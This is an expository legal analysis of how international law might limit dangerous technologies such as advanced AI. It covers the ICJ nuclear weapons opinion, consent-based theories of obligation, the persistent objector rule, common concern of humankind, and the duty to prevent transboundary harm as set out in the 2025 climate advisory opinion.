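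But Guillaume also wrote that no system of law could deprive one of its subjects of the right to defend its own existence. He derived this right from the nature of a legal system, not from states' agreement. If one state's survival can support a right without consent, it is hard to see why the survival of all states could not support a restriction in the same way.

### When the law gives no answer

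A *non liquet*, Latin for "it is not clear", is a court's finding that the law gives no answer. In the second half of part E, the International Court of Justice could not say whether a state may use nuclear weapons to save itself, which looks very much like a *non liquet*.

Schwebel found this astounding. The jurists who drafted the statute of the Court's predecessor in 1920 had allowed judges to apply general principles of law partly so that they would never have to find that the law gave no answer. Higgins (1996), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Higgins*, said that such a finding, known as non liquet, had no place in the Court's case law. She did not accept conflicting rules as an excuse, because judges are there to decide which rule prevails in a particular case and to give their reasons. For example, states may not use force, but they may do so in self-defence, and they must keep their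 treaties, but may end them on certain grounds.

Higgins thought the values that international law seeks to protect should guide that decision, and in this case above all the physical survival of peoples, which is a common interest. But she was not sure that declaring every use of nuclear weapons illegal would best protect mankind, because some states possessed them outside the treaty system and others were trying to get them. So a judge who put survival first could still decline to find that the law bans every use.

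Judges who considered nuclear weapons unlawful were just as unhappy that the Court gave no answer. Koroma believed that a court of law should be able to decide the matter (*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Koroma*). Weeramantry thought existing law clear enough to condemn every use, but he objected less to non liquet in principle (*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Weeramantry*). He wrote that if the law gave no indication either way, the Court should say so, and that this might stimulate the law's development.

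Shahabuddeen argued that a gap could not arise. If international law contained nothing about nuclear weapons, the default rule would settle whether using them was lawful. Their use would be lawful if states may do whatever no rule prohibits, and unlawful if states need authorisation for an act of this kind.

The Lotus principle, that states may do whatever international law does not prohibit, assumes that every act is either lawful or unlawful. Bruno Simma, a German judge on the International Court of Justice, questioned that assumption in 2010. The General Assembly had asked the Court whether Kosovo's declaration of independence from Serbia accorded with international law. The Court found no rule prohibiting the declaration and concluded that it did not violate international law. Simma voted with the majority but wrote separately to criticise its reasoning as an outdated use of the Lotus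 principle. He wrote that international law may be deliberately neutral about an act, and that acts it does not prohibit may be merely tolerated, permissible or desirable. In his view, the Court could also have considered whether international law entitled Kosovo's leaders to declare independence, not only whether it prohibited them from doing so.

In Simma's view, the lack of a prohibition does not give a state that builds a dangerous technology a right that others must respect. This point is of some use in diplomatic arguments, where governments like to describe their projects as the exercise of a sovereign right. But a state still does not breach international law by doing something the law merely tolerates.

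### Whether sovereignty includes a power to destroy

Shahabuddeen tried hardest to derive a legal conclusion from the common interest. He retold a story from Herodotus in which King Cambyses of Persia asked his judges whether he could marry his sister. They found no law that allowed it, but they found one that let the king do as he pleased. Shahabuddeen suggested that approving nuclear weapons because no law forbids them would be giving the same kind of answer about destroying the planet.

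He offered several solutions. In two of them, he accepted the Lotus principle and looked for the missing prohibition in the Charter. He argued that a nuclear war that could end mankind would destroy neutral states, so no state could justify it as self-defence. He also argued that the Charter is based on the assumption that mankind will continue, so an act that would end mankind could count as prohibited under the Charter.

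Shahabuddeen's more interesting argument does not depend on a prohibition. Sovereignty exists only within a system of several states, which the Lotus judges described as "co-existing independent communities". The existence of the others limits what each may do. A state that ended civilisation would destroy all the others, along with the basis of every legal right, including its own. No state can therefore have a right to do this, even if no rule forbids it. The Lotus judges never considered such a power, because they were dealing with a collision at sea. Their judgment therefore does not prevent a court from requiring authorisation for it, and Shahabuddeen found no such authorisation.

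The argument is attractive because it starts from sovereign equality, the same premise that the state building the technology relies on. Weeramantry also rejected the claim that whatever international law does not prohibit is permitted, though he relied on the Charter's limits on force, which the Court had unanimously endorsed in part C.

This argument may not apply to the development of a technology. A state that builds a technology is not ending civilisation, and its government will say it does not intend to. Shahabuddeen faced a similar problem with small nuclear weapons, since one depth charge would not kill everyone. He replied that the risk of annihilation is what matters, and that every use carries this risk because it may escalate. One could try to extend this reasoning to development, but Shahabuddeen did not, and Weeramantry expressly excluded possession, assembly and testing from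 his opinion.

Shahabuddeen also required evidence that the international community considers a weapon capable of annihilating mankind; he thought the capability alone was insufficient. For nuclear weapons, he could cite a document that the General Assembly adopted by consensus in 1978, which referred to "an unprecedented threat of self-extinction". He had no comparable evidence about biological and chemical weapons, and he allowed that the legal consequences might differ for them. A state developing a new technology would ask for a similar document about that technology.

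### Theories of obligation without consent

Academic lawyers have tried to explain more generally how a state can owe duties it never accepted. Simma did so, before he became a judge, in *From Bilateralism to Community Interest in International Law* (1994). In his account, older international law consists mostly of duties between pairs of states, which the two can trade or waive as they like. Some values are too important to leave to such bargains, and states have acknowledged this by recognising jus cogens and obligations erga omnes. International law therefore protects community interests as well as those of individual states. In Simma's account, no single state can bargain these values away, but they count in law because states collectively treat them as everyone's concern.

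Christian Tomuschat argues in *Obligations Arising for States Without or Against Their Will* (1993) that a limited number of basic rules bind every state whatever its will, much as a constitution binds citizens who never voted for it. His starting point is the newly independent colony, which general international law binds from the first day although it had no part in making that law. He adds that a state could not create its own sovereign equality by consenting to it. The example of new states seems to refute the claim that every duty depends on the consent of the state that owes it. It gives less support for binding an existing state to an emerging limit that it has resisted from the start, because a new state joins a system whose rules others have already settled.

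Jonathan Charney's argument in *Universal International Law* (1993) applies most closely to dangerous technologies. Some problems threaten every state, and a single state that stays outside the common effort may ruin it. Charney reasoned that states accept the international legal system as a whole rather than consenting to each rule separately. The system can therefore bind all states, including objectors, to a rule that nearly all states support as law in a forum open to all. A critic would deny that states ever accepted this way of making law. The UN Charter partly supports the critic, since it lets the General Assembly only make recommendations on armaments. Even on Charney's view, a common interest binds an objector only through a rule that other states have debated and adopted.

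Eyal Benvenisti proposes more limited duties in *Sovereigns as Trustees of Humanity* (2013). He compares today's states to the owners of flats in one crowded building, whose decisions constantly affect neighbours who have no vote. He argues that governments therefore hold their powers partly on trust for humanity. They should consider foreigners' interests, give them a hearing, and accommodate them where this places little burden on their own citizens. These duties would be a real change for a government that now develops a technology in secret, but it could still go ahead after hearing and honestly considering every foreign objection.

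Nico Krisch's *The Decay of Consent* (2014) observes that requiring consent gives every state a veto over global public goods, which are benefits, such as a stable climate, that reach everyone, including those who did nothing to provide them. Krisch found that formal international law had moved away from consent less than this problem would suggest, while much of the real decision-making had shifted to informal bodies and to powerful states acting alone.

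Prosper Weil warned in *Towards Relative Normativity in International Law?* (1983) that because the international community cannot speak for itself, some states will claim to speak for it. Weil expected these to be the most powerful states or the most numerous. If their view can bind all other states, they have a power to legislate that nobody gave them, and states are no longer sovereign equals. Requiring consent can let a reckless government avoid limits, but it also protects weak states from strong ones.

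A rule that binds states without their consent could limit a powerful state whose technology mostly endangers people elsewhere. But leading states could also use it against their rivals, by declaring a technology a danger to mankind just after they had built it and before the rivals had. The Non-Proliferation Treaty reserves the status of nuclear-weapon state for states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The other parties accepted that line when they joined, but it would be much harder to defend as a rule imposed on them in mankind's name.

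### The persistent objector

A state that stays silent while a custom forms will usually be bound by it, even if it never expressly agreed. Under the persistent objector rule, a state is exempt if it objects while the custom is forming, but not if it first objects afterwards. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that studies and drafts international law, said in 2018 that the state must object clearly, make its objection known to other states, and keep objecting.

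The usual authority for exempting a state that has always opposed a rule is a 1951 judgment in a dispute over fishing waters between the United Kingdom and Norway. The United Kingdom relied on a supposed rule that a bay counts as a state's internal waters only if its mouth is no more than ten miles wide. The International Court of Justice found that no such general rule existed, and added that it would not have applied to Norway anyway, because Norway had always opposed it. The court did not need this added remark to decide the point, so the exemption has a rather weak basis in case law. Charney was sceptical of the exemption, but the Commission's version is the safer guide to what a court would now say.

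A state cannot exempt itself from a jus cogens norm by objecting to it. South Africa's long defence of apartheid did not exempt it from the prohibition of apartheid. In principle, other states could therefore defeat an objection to a limit on a technology by showing that the limit is jus cogens. But the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires the international community of states as a whole to accept and recognise such a norm. A single state cannot prevent that by refusing, although the International Law Commission looks for acceptance by a very large and representative majority of states, and a majority that leaves out all the main developers of a technology may not be representative.

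If most states begin to say that nobody may build a dangerous technology beyond a certain point, but the state leading its development says from the outset that it accepts no such rule, that state is exempt from any custom that forms. The custom would then bind mainly states that could not have built the technology anyway.

A customary rule against developing a dangerous technology may not form at all. In the 1969 North Sea Continental Shelf cases, the International Court of Justice said that the practice behind a new custom must include that of states "whose interests are specially affected". A leading developer will claim to be one of them, and its daily conduct contradicts the proposed rule. The states that an accident would harm could fairly claim the same status, but it would be strange to recognize a custom against development that no developer followed.

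Schwebel made this point about nuclear weapons. Five major powers possessed them with the support of allies, and together these states held much of the world's military and economic strength, so he said that possession was not the practice of a "lone and secondary persistent objector". He thought this practice had prevented a general belief that the weapons were illegal from forming, though he did not claim that it had created a right to use them. The General Assembly's 1961 resolution against nuclear weapons had passed by 55 votes to 20, with 26 abstentions, and he saw the repetition of such resolutions against strong opposition as a sign of failure. One may object to the weight he gave to power, but the Court's majority had also treated the practice of deterrence as evidence against a customary prohibition.

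Shahabuddeen noticed that states that considered nuclear weapons lawful could prevent a new prohibition, just as states that considered them unlawful could prevent the repeal of an old one. The law would therefore stay as it was when the nuclear age began. This makes the rules already in force when any new technology arrives very important.

### From a shared interest to a rule

A common interest can affect how lawyers apply existing rules. Under the Lotus judgment, doubt about whether an existing rule covers a new technology is resolved in favour of the state that builds it. If Bedjaoui and Simma are right, that doubt does not settle the question, and a judge may ask, as Higgins did, which reading better protects people's survival.

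Shahabuddeen added that a general principle does not need fresh opinio juris for each new weapon, because a rule that did would hardly count as a principle. He was discussing the law of war, but the reasoning seems to hold for any established general duty. It is also the best answer to a persistent objector, because a state cannot escape an old duty merely by objecting to its latest application.

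Even if a court accepts that no state has a right to risk mankind's survival, it would still have to decide what the state building the technology must stop doing. The prohibition could cover all research on the technology or only work above a certain scale. The court would also have to decide how likely a disaster must be and whose estimate counts. If any risk is too much, the prohibition would cover work on pathogens that also leads to vaccines, in which everyone has an interest as well. Even states that agree completely about the danger could set different limits.

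The common interest is a good reason to limit a dangerous technology, and it makes a refusal to discuss a limit hard to defend. But someone still has to decide what the limit is. States can do so in a treaty or through custom that develops over time, and the Security Council can do so under the authority states gave it when they joined the United Nations. A court that set the limit itself, with no rule to apply, would be legislating.

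## Common concern of humankind: what the status does and does not require

States call climate change and the conservation of biological diversity a "common concern of humankind", a term for problems that arise inside national borders but matter to all states. Governments once treated many of the causes, such as power stations, farming and deforestation, as their own affair. A state that wants limits on a dangerous technology would naturally seek the same status for it, but lawyers disagree about what the status requires.

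### How a domestic activity becomes everyone's business

What counts as a matter of domestic jurisdiction can change. The Permanent Court of International Justice said in 1923, in a dispute about nationality in Tunis and Morocco, that the answer is relative and depends on how international relations develop. States can take a subject out of domestic jurisdiction by making treaties about it. They can also take the weaker step of agreeing that it concerns them all and leaving the rules for later.

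For the climate, states began with the weaker step of recognising a common concern. The International Court of Justice recounts the history in its 2025 opinion on climate change, reprinted in the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025). On 6 December 1988, in resolution 43/53, the General Assembly recognised for the first time that climate change is a "common concern of mankind", because the climate is an essential condition for life on earth. It wanted states to confront the problem "within a global framework". It also endorsed the creation of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments, but it did not limit any state's emissions.

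The preambles of two 1992 conventions use the phrase, with "humankind" in place of "mankind". The parties to the Framework Convention on Climate Change acknowledged that change in the Earth's climate and its adverse effects are a common concern, and the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity said the same of the conservation of biological diversity. The concern is carefully worded to cover climate change and conservation, not the climate or the species themselves. States keep sovereignty over their own coal and forests, as the parties to both conventions reaffirmed.

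In the preamble to the Paris Agreement of 2015, the parties again acknowledged that climate change is a common concern of humankind, and concluded that they "should" consider their respective obligations on matters such as human rights when they act on it. This conclusion is modest, because "should" is weaker than "shall" and the parties already have these obligations.

A preamble explains why states are making a treaty and helps lawyers interpret it, while the duties are normally in the articles. Recognition as a common concern therefore affects what a government can say more than what it must do. The government can no longer dismiss questions about its power stations as interference, but recognition does not require it to close any particular number of them. *Sovereignty Strikes Back* (Ahmad and Bogdanova, 2025) identifies one firmer consequence. States that trade emission reductions under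 the Paris Agreement must report how each arrangement reflects the preamble's paragraph on common concern. This duty covers only reporting, and the parties had to adopt a separate decision to create it.

### Why common heritage is a different status

In 1988 Malta asked the General Assembly to treat the climate as part of the common heritage of mankind, but the Assembly chose "common concern" instead. Under Article 136 of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the seabed beyond national jurisdiction and its resources are the common heritage of mankind. The convention bars national claims to them, puts mining there under an international authority that acts on behalf of mankind as a whole, and provides for sharing the proceeds. Common heritage status thus takes a place and its resources out of national ownership, while common concern status applies to a problem, wherever its causes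 lie, and does not change who owns anything.

Magalhaes (2022), writing for the campaign group Common Home of Humanity, argues that states should have recognised a stable climate as common heritage, and that by addressing only the problem of climate change they confined themselves to avoiding, reducing or offsetting emissions. He may be right about the climate, but states have accepted common heritage for areas that none of them already held. To extend it to a technology, they would have to take laboratories and know-how from the governments and firms that own them, and it is hard to imagine the leading developers agreeing.

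States faced a similar choice when they negotiated the 2023 agreement on biodiversity beyond national jurisdiction. According to Ahmad and Bogdanova, the International Union for Conservation of Nature pressed for common concern as a general principle, arguing that states already recognised the protection of biodiversity as a common concern. Despite this good analogy with an accepted case, the parties kept to common heritage, the approach they knew from the seabed.

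### The dispute over the atmosphere

The International Law Commission took up the protection of the atmosphere in 2013, on the understanding that it would not interfere with political negotiations or fill gaps in existing treaties. Its special rapporteur, Shinya Murase, proposed a guideline in 2015 declaring the degradation of the atmosphere a common concern of humankind. He saw common concern as part of a "trinity" with the obligations to prevent harm and to cooperate.

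Other members of the International Law Commission were unsure what effect the guideline would have. In the *Summary records of the first part of the sixty-seventh session* (2015), one member described it as a statement of general principle, unlike the next guideline, which asserted an obligation. He wanted the common concern to be the protection of the atmosphere, not its degradation.

The drafting committee went further that May and removed the guideline. In the International Law Commission's *Protection of the atmosphere* (2015), the idea appears only in the preamble, which calls protecting the atmosphere "a pressing concern of the international community as a whole". The Commission explained that the legal consequences of common concern were still unclear, and that it preferred to state the gravity of the problem as a fact rather than a norm. The new phrase had no history in the climate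 treaties that anyone could use to argue for new duties, though it may sound just as strong to an outsider. Most of the governments that commented supported the change, including China, France, Japan and Finland (speaking for the Nordic countries). Germany, Portugal and Micronesia preferred the original. The Commission kept the weaker phrase in the complete draft it adopted in 2018.

States put "common concern of humankind" into the Paris Agreement seven months after the International Law Commission's drafting committee had removed it from the draft on protection of the atmosphere. Ahmad and Bogdanova report that governments' views then changed overwhelmingly. Finland, Japan, Germany, the Netherlands, Portugal, and Antigua and Barbuda now asked for the phrase to be restored. Murase told the Commission in April 2021 that such comments would inform the final reading. The preamble to the Commission's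 *Protection of the atmosphere* (2021) again calls atmospheric pollution and degradation "a common concern of humankind".

Ahmad and Bogdanova treat this as strong evidence that states broadly accept common concern as a legal expression. States did accept the wording, but the Commission noted in its commentary that scholars are divided on its scope, content and consequences. According to the commentary, the phrase identifies a problem that needs everyone's cooperation, but does not by itself create rights or obligations, and does not entail obligations erga omnes under the guidelines. Separate guidelines set out the obligations on due diligence, impact assessment and cooperation, though the guidelines as a whole are not a treaty. The phrase therefore returned to the preamble without the consequences that Murase's critics had feared.

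### Thomas Cottier's three duties

The Swiss trade lawyer Thomas Cottier has worked out the fullest theory of what common concern ought to require. His former doctoral students Ahmad and Bogdanova describe it. A problem qualifies as a common concern if it crosses borders, needs collective action, and is likely to damage global peace, stability and welfare. Once states recognise such a problem, Cottier argues, they have duties to cooperate, to act at home, and to secure compliance by others.

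To cooperate, states must consult openly and in good faith, set up suitable institutions, and promptly carry out what they agree. Cottier wants to judge cooperation by its results as well as its procedure. Each state must also do what he calls "homework", which means taking adequate steps within its own jurisdiction, as far as its resources and fairness allow. These steps may go beyond its treaty commitments. To secure compliance, states must act against those that refuse to help, for instance through trade measures. Such measures must be necessary and proportionate, and the states that take them must give notice and accept judicial review.

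The three duties complement each other. An agreement is worth little if nobody carries it out, and a state that acts at home will resent others that benefit without acting. Cottier thinks existing rights to act for the common interest are insufficient because states use them only when it suits them politically and economically, so he wants a responsibility to act.

Cottier and his co-authors have been fairly open that the principle of common concern may not yet be law. *The Emerging Principle of Common Concern* (Cottier 2012) describes how the principle "should" work. *Responsibility to Protect (R2P) and the Emerging Principle of Common Concern* (Schefer and Cottier 2012) presents it as obliging states to cooperate and empowering them to act if cooperation fails, which is less than a duty to police others. *The Principle of Common Concern and Climate Change* (Cottier, Aerni and colleagues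 2014) still calls the principle emerging. The publisher's description of *The Prospects of Common Concern of Humankind in International Law* (Cottier and Ahmad) calls it a "future legal principle".

The main objection is that state practice clearly supports only the duty to cooperate. Even for that duty, Ahmad and Bogdanova concede that no legal instrument yet formally derives it from recognition of a common concern, though scholars broadly accept the link. States accept duties to act at home on climate change, but these come from treaties and the general duty to prevent harm. A duty to punish unwilling states has the least support, since lawyers still debate whether states that have suffered no injury may take countermeasures. Ahmad and Bogdanova also note a practical difficulty, which is that the economies strong enough to sanction others for withholding low-carbon technology are themselves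 its largest sources.

Cottier's respect for consent creates a further problem. He answers the charge that the theory overrides sovereignty by saying that no state is compelled to subscribe to it. But then a government that never agreed that its technology was a common concern, which is the kind of government other states are worried about, could presumably decline all three duties.

### What the International Court said in 2025

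The International Court of Justice had a good opportunity to settle the argument when the General Assembly asked it about states' obligations on climate change. The Court used the phrase "common concern of humankind" several times, but sparingly.

In paragraph 95, the Court defined the scope of its inquiry to cover all acts and omissions that allow greenhouse gas emissions to harm the climate, including those of private actors under a state's jurisdiction or effective control. It said a broad scope was "particularly apt" for a problem of such magnitude and recalled that the General Assembly had called climate change a common concern. This passage concerns the breadth of the inquiry, not the content of any duty. In paragraph 155, the Court quoted the preamble to the Paris Agreement to show that fairness between generations was relevant.

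The Court established the duty to cooperate in paragraphs 140 to 142, without mentioning common concern. It relied on the Charter, the 1970 declaration on friendly relations, environmental treaties and declarations, and related state practice. It also reasoned that shared resources call for good faith, and that uncoordinated efforts by individual states may achieve little. Commentators quote the later paragraph 308, which begins "Climate change is a common concern" and then calls cooperation "a pressing need and a legal obligation". Read alone, that paragraph seems to derive the obligation from the concern. Because the duty was already part of customary law, common concern explains why it matters but does not create it.

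Another omission supports this reading. In paragraph 161 the Court listed the principles that guide the interpretation of the main rules: sustainable development, common but differentiated responsibilities, equity, intergenerational equity and precaution. It did not list common concern. This may be because the participants had not proposed it as a separate principle in the list the Court recorded, but a court that meant to announce a new legal principle would probably have included it.

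Common concern has a larger role in paragraph 440, where the Court asked to whom states owe their climate obligations. It held that the customary obligations are erga omnes, because all states have a common interest in protecting commons such as the atmosphere and the high seas. For the treaty obligations, it recalled that the parties had acknowledged a common concern, and concluded that each party owes these obligations to all the others. Here the phrase is one reason every party may complain of a breach, though it adds nothing to what a party must do. That is still more legal effect than the International Law Commission was willing to give it in 2021.

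Popular accounts claim more for common concern. Uhm (2025), in *The ICJ Gives 'Common Concern' Principle Legal Teeth*, counts eleven mentions of the phrase and says that the Court affirmed it as a legal principle, and even "as a legal obligation". The count proves little, because in several places the Court was only reporting what states had written in earlier texts. The Court did call cooperation a legal obligation, as Uhm says, but it did not call common concern one. She also links states' duty to regulate companies to the Assembly's phrase in paragraph 95, but the Court developed that duty as part of the due diligence that customary law requires.

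Jahn and Suchantke, in *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change*, make a more careful case for a strong reading. They argue that the Court used common concern to reinforce the duties of prevention and cooperation, and that it now treats states as trustees of the climate. The first claim is fair if "reinforce" means supporting duties that have another basis. The second goes beyond the text, since paragraph 156 describes present generations, not states, as trustees of humanity and does not give states new duties as trustees. The Court added that fairness between generations guides how rules are interpreted, but only within the limits of those rules.

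### What the duty to cooperate requires

The duty to cooperate imposes real requirements on states, whatever its relation to common concern. The Court said in paragraph 304 that states need not conclude treaties, but must make good-faith efforts to reach suitable forms of collective action. They have some choice of means, but may not use it as an excuse to refrain from cooperating or to present their efforts as entirely voluntary and beyond scrutiny. If the existing treaties no longer serve their purpose, the customary duties to cooperate and prevent harm determine whether states need further ones.

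The duty to cooperate on climate change does not require negotiations to reach a particular result, unlike the disarmament duty that the Court found in 1996, but it clearly binds every state. Foster (2025), in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, gives the example of the United States, which remains bound by customary law on climate change after leaving the Paris Agreement.

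The Court also said that a non-party may in certain instances satisfy its customary obligations by cooperating with the parties in an equivalent way. Otherwise, it has "the full burden of demonstrating" that its policies conform to those obligations (paragraph 315). This reverses the burden of proof that the Lotus principle would suggest, because the customary duty is already settled and an uncooperative state must show that it is meeting it.

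This burden does not extend to a danger just because somebody calls it a common concern. The Court said that the duty to cooperate lies at the core of the Charter, but the customary duty it identified is to cooperate in protecting the environment, and it pointed to practice in that field. A state that asserts the same duty for a technology that endangers people in other ways would need to point to separate practice.

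### Science as a shared responsibility and as a right

States have also made commitments about science itself. In 1975 the General Assembly adopted a Declaration on the Use of Scientific and Technological Progress in the Interests of Peace and for the Benefit of Mankind. It called on all states to cooperate so that the results of science serve peace, development and human rights, and to protect their populations from the harmful effects of misuse. It also called on them not to use scientific achievements to violate another state's sovereignty or wage aggressive war. The Assembly wrote "shall" throughout, but such a declaration is only a recommendation. It also deals mostly with misuse, so a state whose research is dangerous even when nobody misuses it could argue with some justice that the declaration barely applies to it.

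The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights of 1966 is a binding treaty. Under Article 15, the parties recognise everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and undertake to respect the freedom indispensable for scientific research. Article 4 allows them to limit these rights, but only by law, in a way compatible with the nature of the rights, and solely to promote the general welfare in a democratic society.

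In 2020 the committee of independent experts that monitors the covenant interpreted Article 15 in its General Comment No. 25. The committee placed a strict burden of justification on governments that restrict the content of research. It also accepted the precautionary principle, under which a government may have to act against unacceptable harm before the science is certain. It listed climate change, the loss of biodiversity, and dangerous technologies such as AI-based autonomous weapons among the gravest risks connected with science. It said that states cannot deal with these risks adequately without international cooperation and should promote multilateral agreements to prevent them. General comments do not bind states, but courts and governments often treat them as serious guides.

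The freedom of research belongs to researchers, who can assert it mainly against their own government. It does not give that government a right against other states to build what it likes. It does affect how states should write a limit, because a limit on specified dangerous experiments would be much easier to defend under Article 4 than a ban on a whole field, including harmless work and work that cures disease, which would be difficult to defend. The right to share in the benefits also gives poorer countries a legitimate complaint against any limit that simply preserves the lead of those already ahead. Like other treaties, the covenant binds only states that consent to it, and the United States has signed but never ratified it.

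### What a new candidate would have to show

No treaty contains a test for common concern. But states have accepted climate change and the conservation of biodiversity, and the Commission has added the pollution and degradation of the atmosphere. These cases have enough in common to suggest what a new candidate would need:

1. At least some of the causes lie within national territory or control. If the problem is only about who may use a shared area, common heritage or ordinary treaty rules fit it better.
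2. The harm could reach all states, including those that did nothing to cause it. The Commission stressed in its commentary that "all may be affected".
3. No state can prevent the harm by acting alone, because others could still cause it.
4. The harm threatens something on which human life or welfare depends, as the General Assembly said of the climate.
5. States have recognised the problem as a common concern together, in a treaty or in a resolution with very broad support.

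Scholars can argue for the first four, but only states can supply the fifth. Cottier's group argued for treating economic inequality, monetary instability, migration and marine plastic as common concerns. Murase also thought that, where practice was undeveloped, it was legitimate to reason by analogy from accepted cases. Such arguments can persuade governments, but they do not confer the status. The Commission took from 2013 to 2021 to settle on the phrase even for the atmosphere, which is closely tied to climate change.

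Common concern status does not require certainty about the harm. In 1988 the General Assembly recognised climate change as a common concern when it had only "emerging evidence" that rising concentrations of greenhouse gases could produce global warming, and it also endorsed a body to study the problem. A shared scientific assessment helps, but it need not come first. Governments set up a comparable panel for biodiversity only in 2012, twenty years after the biodiversity convention. States could therefore recognise a dangerous technology as a common concern while experts still disagree about how likely a disaster is.

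## The duty to prevent harm beyond a state's borders

Under customary international law, a state must keep activities under its jurisdiction or control from seriously damaging other states or areas that no state owns. States owe each other this care even before they agree that something is a common concern, which may take years. This duty to prevent significant harm is probably the best candidate for a limit that binds without a new treaty. It applies whether or not anyone has named the technology in advance.

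### From a smelter to the climate

The duty goes back to a dispute over a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, whose fumes damaged farms and forests across the border in Washington State. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or permit others to use it, in a way that causes fumes to injure people or property in another state. The rule applied only if the case was of "serious consequence" and there was "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury. Canada had to answer the claim even though a private company owned the smelter. The tribunal allowed the smelter to keep operating under rules that limited its emissions.

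In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and many sailors died. Nobody proved that Albania had laid the mines, but the International Court of Justice found in 1949 that Albania must have known about them and should have warned approaching ships. The Court relied on every state's obligation not to "knowingly" let others use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights.

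The International Court of Justice recognised a general duty to respect the environment beyond a state's borders in paragraph 29 of its 1996 nuclear weapons opinion. In the 2010 Pulp Mills case, Argentina complained about mills that Uruguay had authorised on the river between them. The Court held that a state must use "all the means at its disposal" to stop activities on its territory from significantly damaging another state's environment. It ruled that Uruguay had broken its duty to notify but found no unlawful pollution, and the operating mill stayed open.

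In its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the Court held that the duty also applies to global environmental problems (paragraph 134), rejecting some states' argument that it covers only direct harm from one country to another. According to the American Society of International Law, this was the fifth unanimous advisory opinion in the Court's history.

The most useful legal change since 1941 for anyone worried about an untested technology is the shift from requiring proof of injury to requiring a risk of harm. The Trail tribunal required clear and convincing evidence of injury, which nobody can provide for a disaster that has not happened. In 2025 the Court said the duty can arise before any harm has occurred, provided there is a risk of significant harm (paragraph 274).

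### Risk, control and knowledge

The Court considers how likely the harm is and how bad it would be when deciding whether a risk is serious enough to trigger the duty (paragraph 275 of the 2025 opinion). It took this approach from a 2024 opinion on climate change by the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. A state must take more care as the probability and gravity of the harm rise. The duty can apply to a factory that will probably poison a river, and to a laboratory that is unlikely to have an accident but could kill millions if it did. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm also expressly include a low probability of disastrous harm.

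The Court did not prescribe a formula that multiplies the probability of harm by the damage. Under such a formula, a one-in-a-thousand chance of ten million deaths would count for as much as the certainty of ten thousand. This would not settle much for advanced AI, since experts disagree enormously about the probability.

The activity must also be under the state's jurisdiction or control. This is easy to show for a laboratory on the state's territory, whoever owns it. It is harder when a company based in one country trains a system on computers in a second, and customers run it in a third. More than one state could then owe the duty, since each controls part of the activity.

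The Court held Albania responsible in 1949 because it knew about the mines. The Court said that control over territory does not by itself prove that a state knew what was happening there, although it can make knowledge easier to infer. Under the 2025 opinion, states can less easily plead ignorance. They must actively seek the scientific information they need to assess a danger (paragraph 283), and whether a significant risk exists is determined objectively (paragraph 300), not by what a government believes. A state too poor to obtain or act on the information may have an excuse, but one that hosts the leading AI companies could hardly claim it.

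Governments that develop a technology often argue that restraint is pointless because a rival would go ahead anyway. The Court answered a similar argument about emissions: no single country causes climate change, but each must still deal with the activities under its own control. Brunnée concludes in *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* that the "drop in the ocean" excuse no longer works. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because a country that cuts its emissions lowers the total a little, while a country that stops AI work alone might only give the lead to a less careful one. Even so, a rival's recklessness does not justify a state leaving its own companies unsupervised. The Court also said that states should, as far as possible, carry out the duty in cooperation with others (paragraph 304), which seems a sensible response to a race.

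### What due diligence involves

The duty requires a state to act with due diligence, which means taking suitable measures in good time. A state is responsible only if it fails to take the measures within its power, so harm alone does not prove a breach. The Court said in paragraph 433 that a state can be responsible even if no damage occurs, although a state that wants compensation must prove damage and its cause. Brunnée considers this an important clarification because some earlier judgments seemed to suggest that failing to assess a risk or notify neighbours breached the duty to prevent only if harm followed. Other states need to be able to complain before a technology's first serious accident if that accident could be irreversible.

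A state first needs a working system of regulation, with laws, administrative procedures, enforcement, and enough vigilance to make them effective (paragraph 281 of the 2025 opinion). This requirement matters a great deal for technologies that private companies develop. Some states had argued that they are not responsible for what companies emit. The Court replied in paragraph 428 that a state is responsible for its own failure to regulate, even if the company's conduct is not attributed to it. In paragraph 427 it listed government decisions that may form part of such a failure, including fossil fuel exploration licences and subsidies. By the same reasoning, a government that subsidised a dangerous private project and exempted it from supervision could not defend itself by arguing that a private company did the work.

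The state must also assess the risk beforehand. In 2010 the Court recognised that general international law may require an environmental impact assessment for industrial projects that could cause significant harm across a border. In 2025 it described this requirement as part of a more general rule on assessing environmental risks (paragraph 297). But each state decides what its assessment covers, in view of the size of the project and the likely harm, so a government that wants a technology can choose which questions the assessment addresses. An assessment done purely as a formality would not satisfy due diligence, but outsiders will struggle to tell a bad assessment from a good one if the project is secret.

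A state must also notify and consult other states when a planned activity creates a risk of significant harm and consultation is needed to work out how to prevent it (paragraph 299). Under the Commission's 2001 articles, if consultations fail, the state may still authorise the activity, but it must take the other states' interests into account.

The Court expects more care from rich and technically advanced states, and more from every state as knowledge improves. It called the standard for the climate "stringent" because scientific reports have put the danger beyond dispute and every state faces it (paragraphs 137 and 138). There is no comparable agreement about catastrophic risks from AI, so a court would probably be slower to set one strict standard for all states. It could still consider non-binding technical standards, which the Court accepted as relevant (paragraph 287). If governments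 and companies agree on voluntary safety practices for AI, a state that lets its companies ignore them may later struggle to show that it took enough care.

### Precaution

A government may fail in its duty to prevent harm if it acknowledges that serious scientists have raised an alarming possibility but waits for proof before it interferes with a promising industry. In paragraph 293 of the 2025 opinion, the Court repeated the 1992 Rio Declaration's principle that where damage could be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. In paragraph 294, the Court made precaution part of due diligence, so a state that disregards "plausible indications of potential risks" does not meet its obligation.

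The Court took these words from a 2011 opinion on deep-seabed mining by a chamber of the law of the sea tribunal. The full tribunal confirmed the link between precaution and due diligence in its 2024 climate opinion. Lawyers have argued for decades over whether precaution is a rule of customary law in its own right, and a state that thought it was not could feel free to ignore it. A state would find it much harder to deny its duty to prevent harm, and the Court has now tied precaution to that duty.

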